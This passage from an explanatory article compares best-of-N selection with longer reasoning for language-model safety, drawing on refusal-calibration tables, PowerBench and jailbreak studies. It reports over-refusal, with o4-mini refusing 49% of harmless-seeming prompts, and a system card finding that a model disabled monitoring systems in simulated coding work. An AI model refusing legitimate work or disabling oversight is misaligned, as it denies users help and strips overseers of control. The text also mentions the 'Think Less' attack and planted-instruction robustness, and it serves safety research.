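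The clearest harm came from distraction. The models had to count two items in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics, and the right answer was always two. For each question, Gema and colleagues drew five answers and ranked them by the length of their reasoning. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest. All five attempts used the same model and prompt, so choosing the shortest would have worked better than choosing the longest. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) tested that rule on mathematics problems and found that picking the shortest of N solutions matched or beat majority voting. The rule would be risky for safety, since the "Think Less" attack exploits brief reasoning.

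### Refusals with reasoning on and off

A model that refuses more harmful requests after reasoning may also refuse more harmless ones, and neither OpenAI's study nor Wu and colleagues' tests would detect this. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, measures both kinds of refusal. Its calibration score is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

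| Model with reasoning | Calibration | Model without reasoning | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.74 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.43 | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.83 |

Only DeepSeek's reasoning model was clearly better than its non-reasoning counterpart. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts but also 49% of harmless ones. Most of the pairs differ in training and some in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Qwen3 pair comes closest because both versions share a base model, and the version without reasoning did better on both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were chosen to look dangerous, and the paper found much smaller differences on ordinary requests.

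The submission also sorted the reasoning by type. When a model weighed reasons for and against complying, it was right on 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless ones. When it assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, it was right on 97% of harmless prompts but only 61% of harmful ones. The kind of reasoning may therefore matter more than the amount, but Qwen3 weighed both sides in most of its reasoning and was still poorly calibrated.

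In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, from winning a promotion to controlling a society. They ran their main tests with reasoning off. In a further test on eight models, the odds of refusal were 0.31 times as high at the first level of reasoning as with reasoning off, and 0.21 times as high at the second. A model that refused 20% of requests with reasoning off would then refuse about 7% at the first level and 5% at the second. Many such requests are legitimate, so the figures don't show whether the drop in refusals was an improvement or a loss of caution.

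Jailbreak tests don't uniformly favour reasoning either. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models, they resisted one kind of jailbreak better with reasoning switched off.

Developers could publish refusal rates at each level of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents performance as a curve over reasoning effort, but its tables of disallowed content give only one figure for each model. The card also reports that, in simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the new model is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. The absolute rates were low, and the comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how extra effort affects either one.

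### Why the two methods help with different mistakes

In best-of-N, no sample influences another, but in a longer chain of reasoning, everything the model has written affects what it writes next. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes this as reshaping the model's distribution of answers. Longer reasoning can raise p, the chance in the earlier formulas that a single answer is good. Selection doesn't change p and is meant to pick out good answers from the samples the model has already produced.

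On planted instructions, QwQ-32B gave a good answer about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% of the time with 16,000. Suppose that these chances were the same for every prompt, and that a judge accepted 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. With enough attempts, selecting among short-reasoning answers would return a good one 84% of the time, and selecting among long-reasoning answers would raise this to 97%. Selecting among short attempts need not use more reasoning tokens than a single long attempt, since 160 short chains contain as many as one long chain.

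But the 35% may be an average over prompts on which the model always succeeds and prompts on which it always fails. In that case, selection would add nothing, while longer reasoning would still reach 75%. The published averages fit both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to sample many answers to each prompt and see how often they differ.

Longer reasoning should therefore help most when the model keeps overlooking a rule in its prompt or one it learned in training. Choosing among answers should help most when only some of the model's attempts are right and a judge can tell which ones.

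When a request is ambiguous, neither choosing among answers nor thinking longer can reveal who is asking. A request for a comparison of online privacy tools, for example, could come from a journalist or from someone in danger. Thinking longer can make the model's decision more consistent, or it can produce more innocent explanations for the request, which would lower the refusal rate. The second effect is one possible explanation for the PowerBench results.

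Selection would also make the decision more consistent, but the judge's preference would determine what that decision is. If half of the answers refuse, best-of-8 refuses 99.6% of the time when the judge prefers refusals and complies equally often when it prefers helpful answers. Extra samples turn even a slight preference into a nearly fixed policy without adding evidence about whether that policy is right. A developer who wants ambiguous requests handled well would have to decide what the judge should prefer, or let the model ask a clarifying question.

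### Does selection add anything to a reasoning model?

On clearly harmful requests, the evidence so far favours choosing among answers, though no study compares it directly with longer reasoning. The open models in Wu and colleagues' tests gained nothing from longer reasoning, while best-of-64 reduced successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by about a third in Lin and Zhang's experiment. This comparison calls for caution because the two studies used different models, attacks and judges, and because longer reasoning clearly helped in OpenAI's goodness@0.1 result.

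STAIR comes closer to testing the combination. Its model already reasoned about risk before answering, and search still raised the goodness score from 0.88 to 0.94. However, the model's reasoning was often only a block or two long, so longer reasoning might have brought the same gain. In the small test of deliberative alignment, by contrast, selection added almost nothing to models that had learned to reason about safety. A judge can't improve a model's decision by choosing among samples if the model makes the same decision in all of them.

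No published safety test seems to compare best-of-N with a longer chain of thought on the same reasoning model at the same budget. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues described the robustness of parallel methods such as best-of-N as "largely unexplored". The existing comparisons at equal budgets measure accuracy on other tasks, and their results conflict.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that chains which build on earlier attempts beat a majority vote among independent chains in 95.6% of their configurations. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, parallel reasoning was around 22% more accurate than making one chain continue with "Wait". Both results may hold because revising an earlier attempt gives the model something specific to improve, while "Wait" only tells it to go on. If so, Wu and colleagues tested a weak form of longer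 reasoning, and a better form could affect refusals more than their flat refusal rates suggest.

Which method helps more also depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which a model has to carry out many steps correctly. A majority vote among answers produced without reasoning gave only a small improvement, far less than reasoning did with about the same number of tokens. A refusal is a much shorter task, but an agent that must follow a safety rule through hundreds of actions faces the same difficulty, and choosing the best of several answers at one step doesn't help it keep track of the rule at the next.
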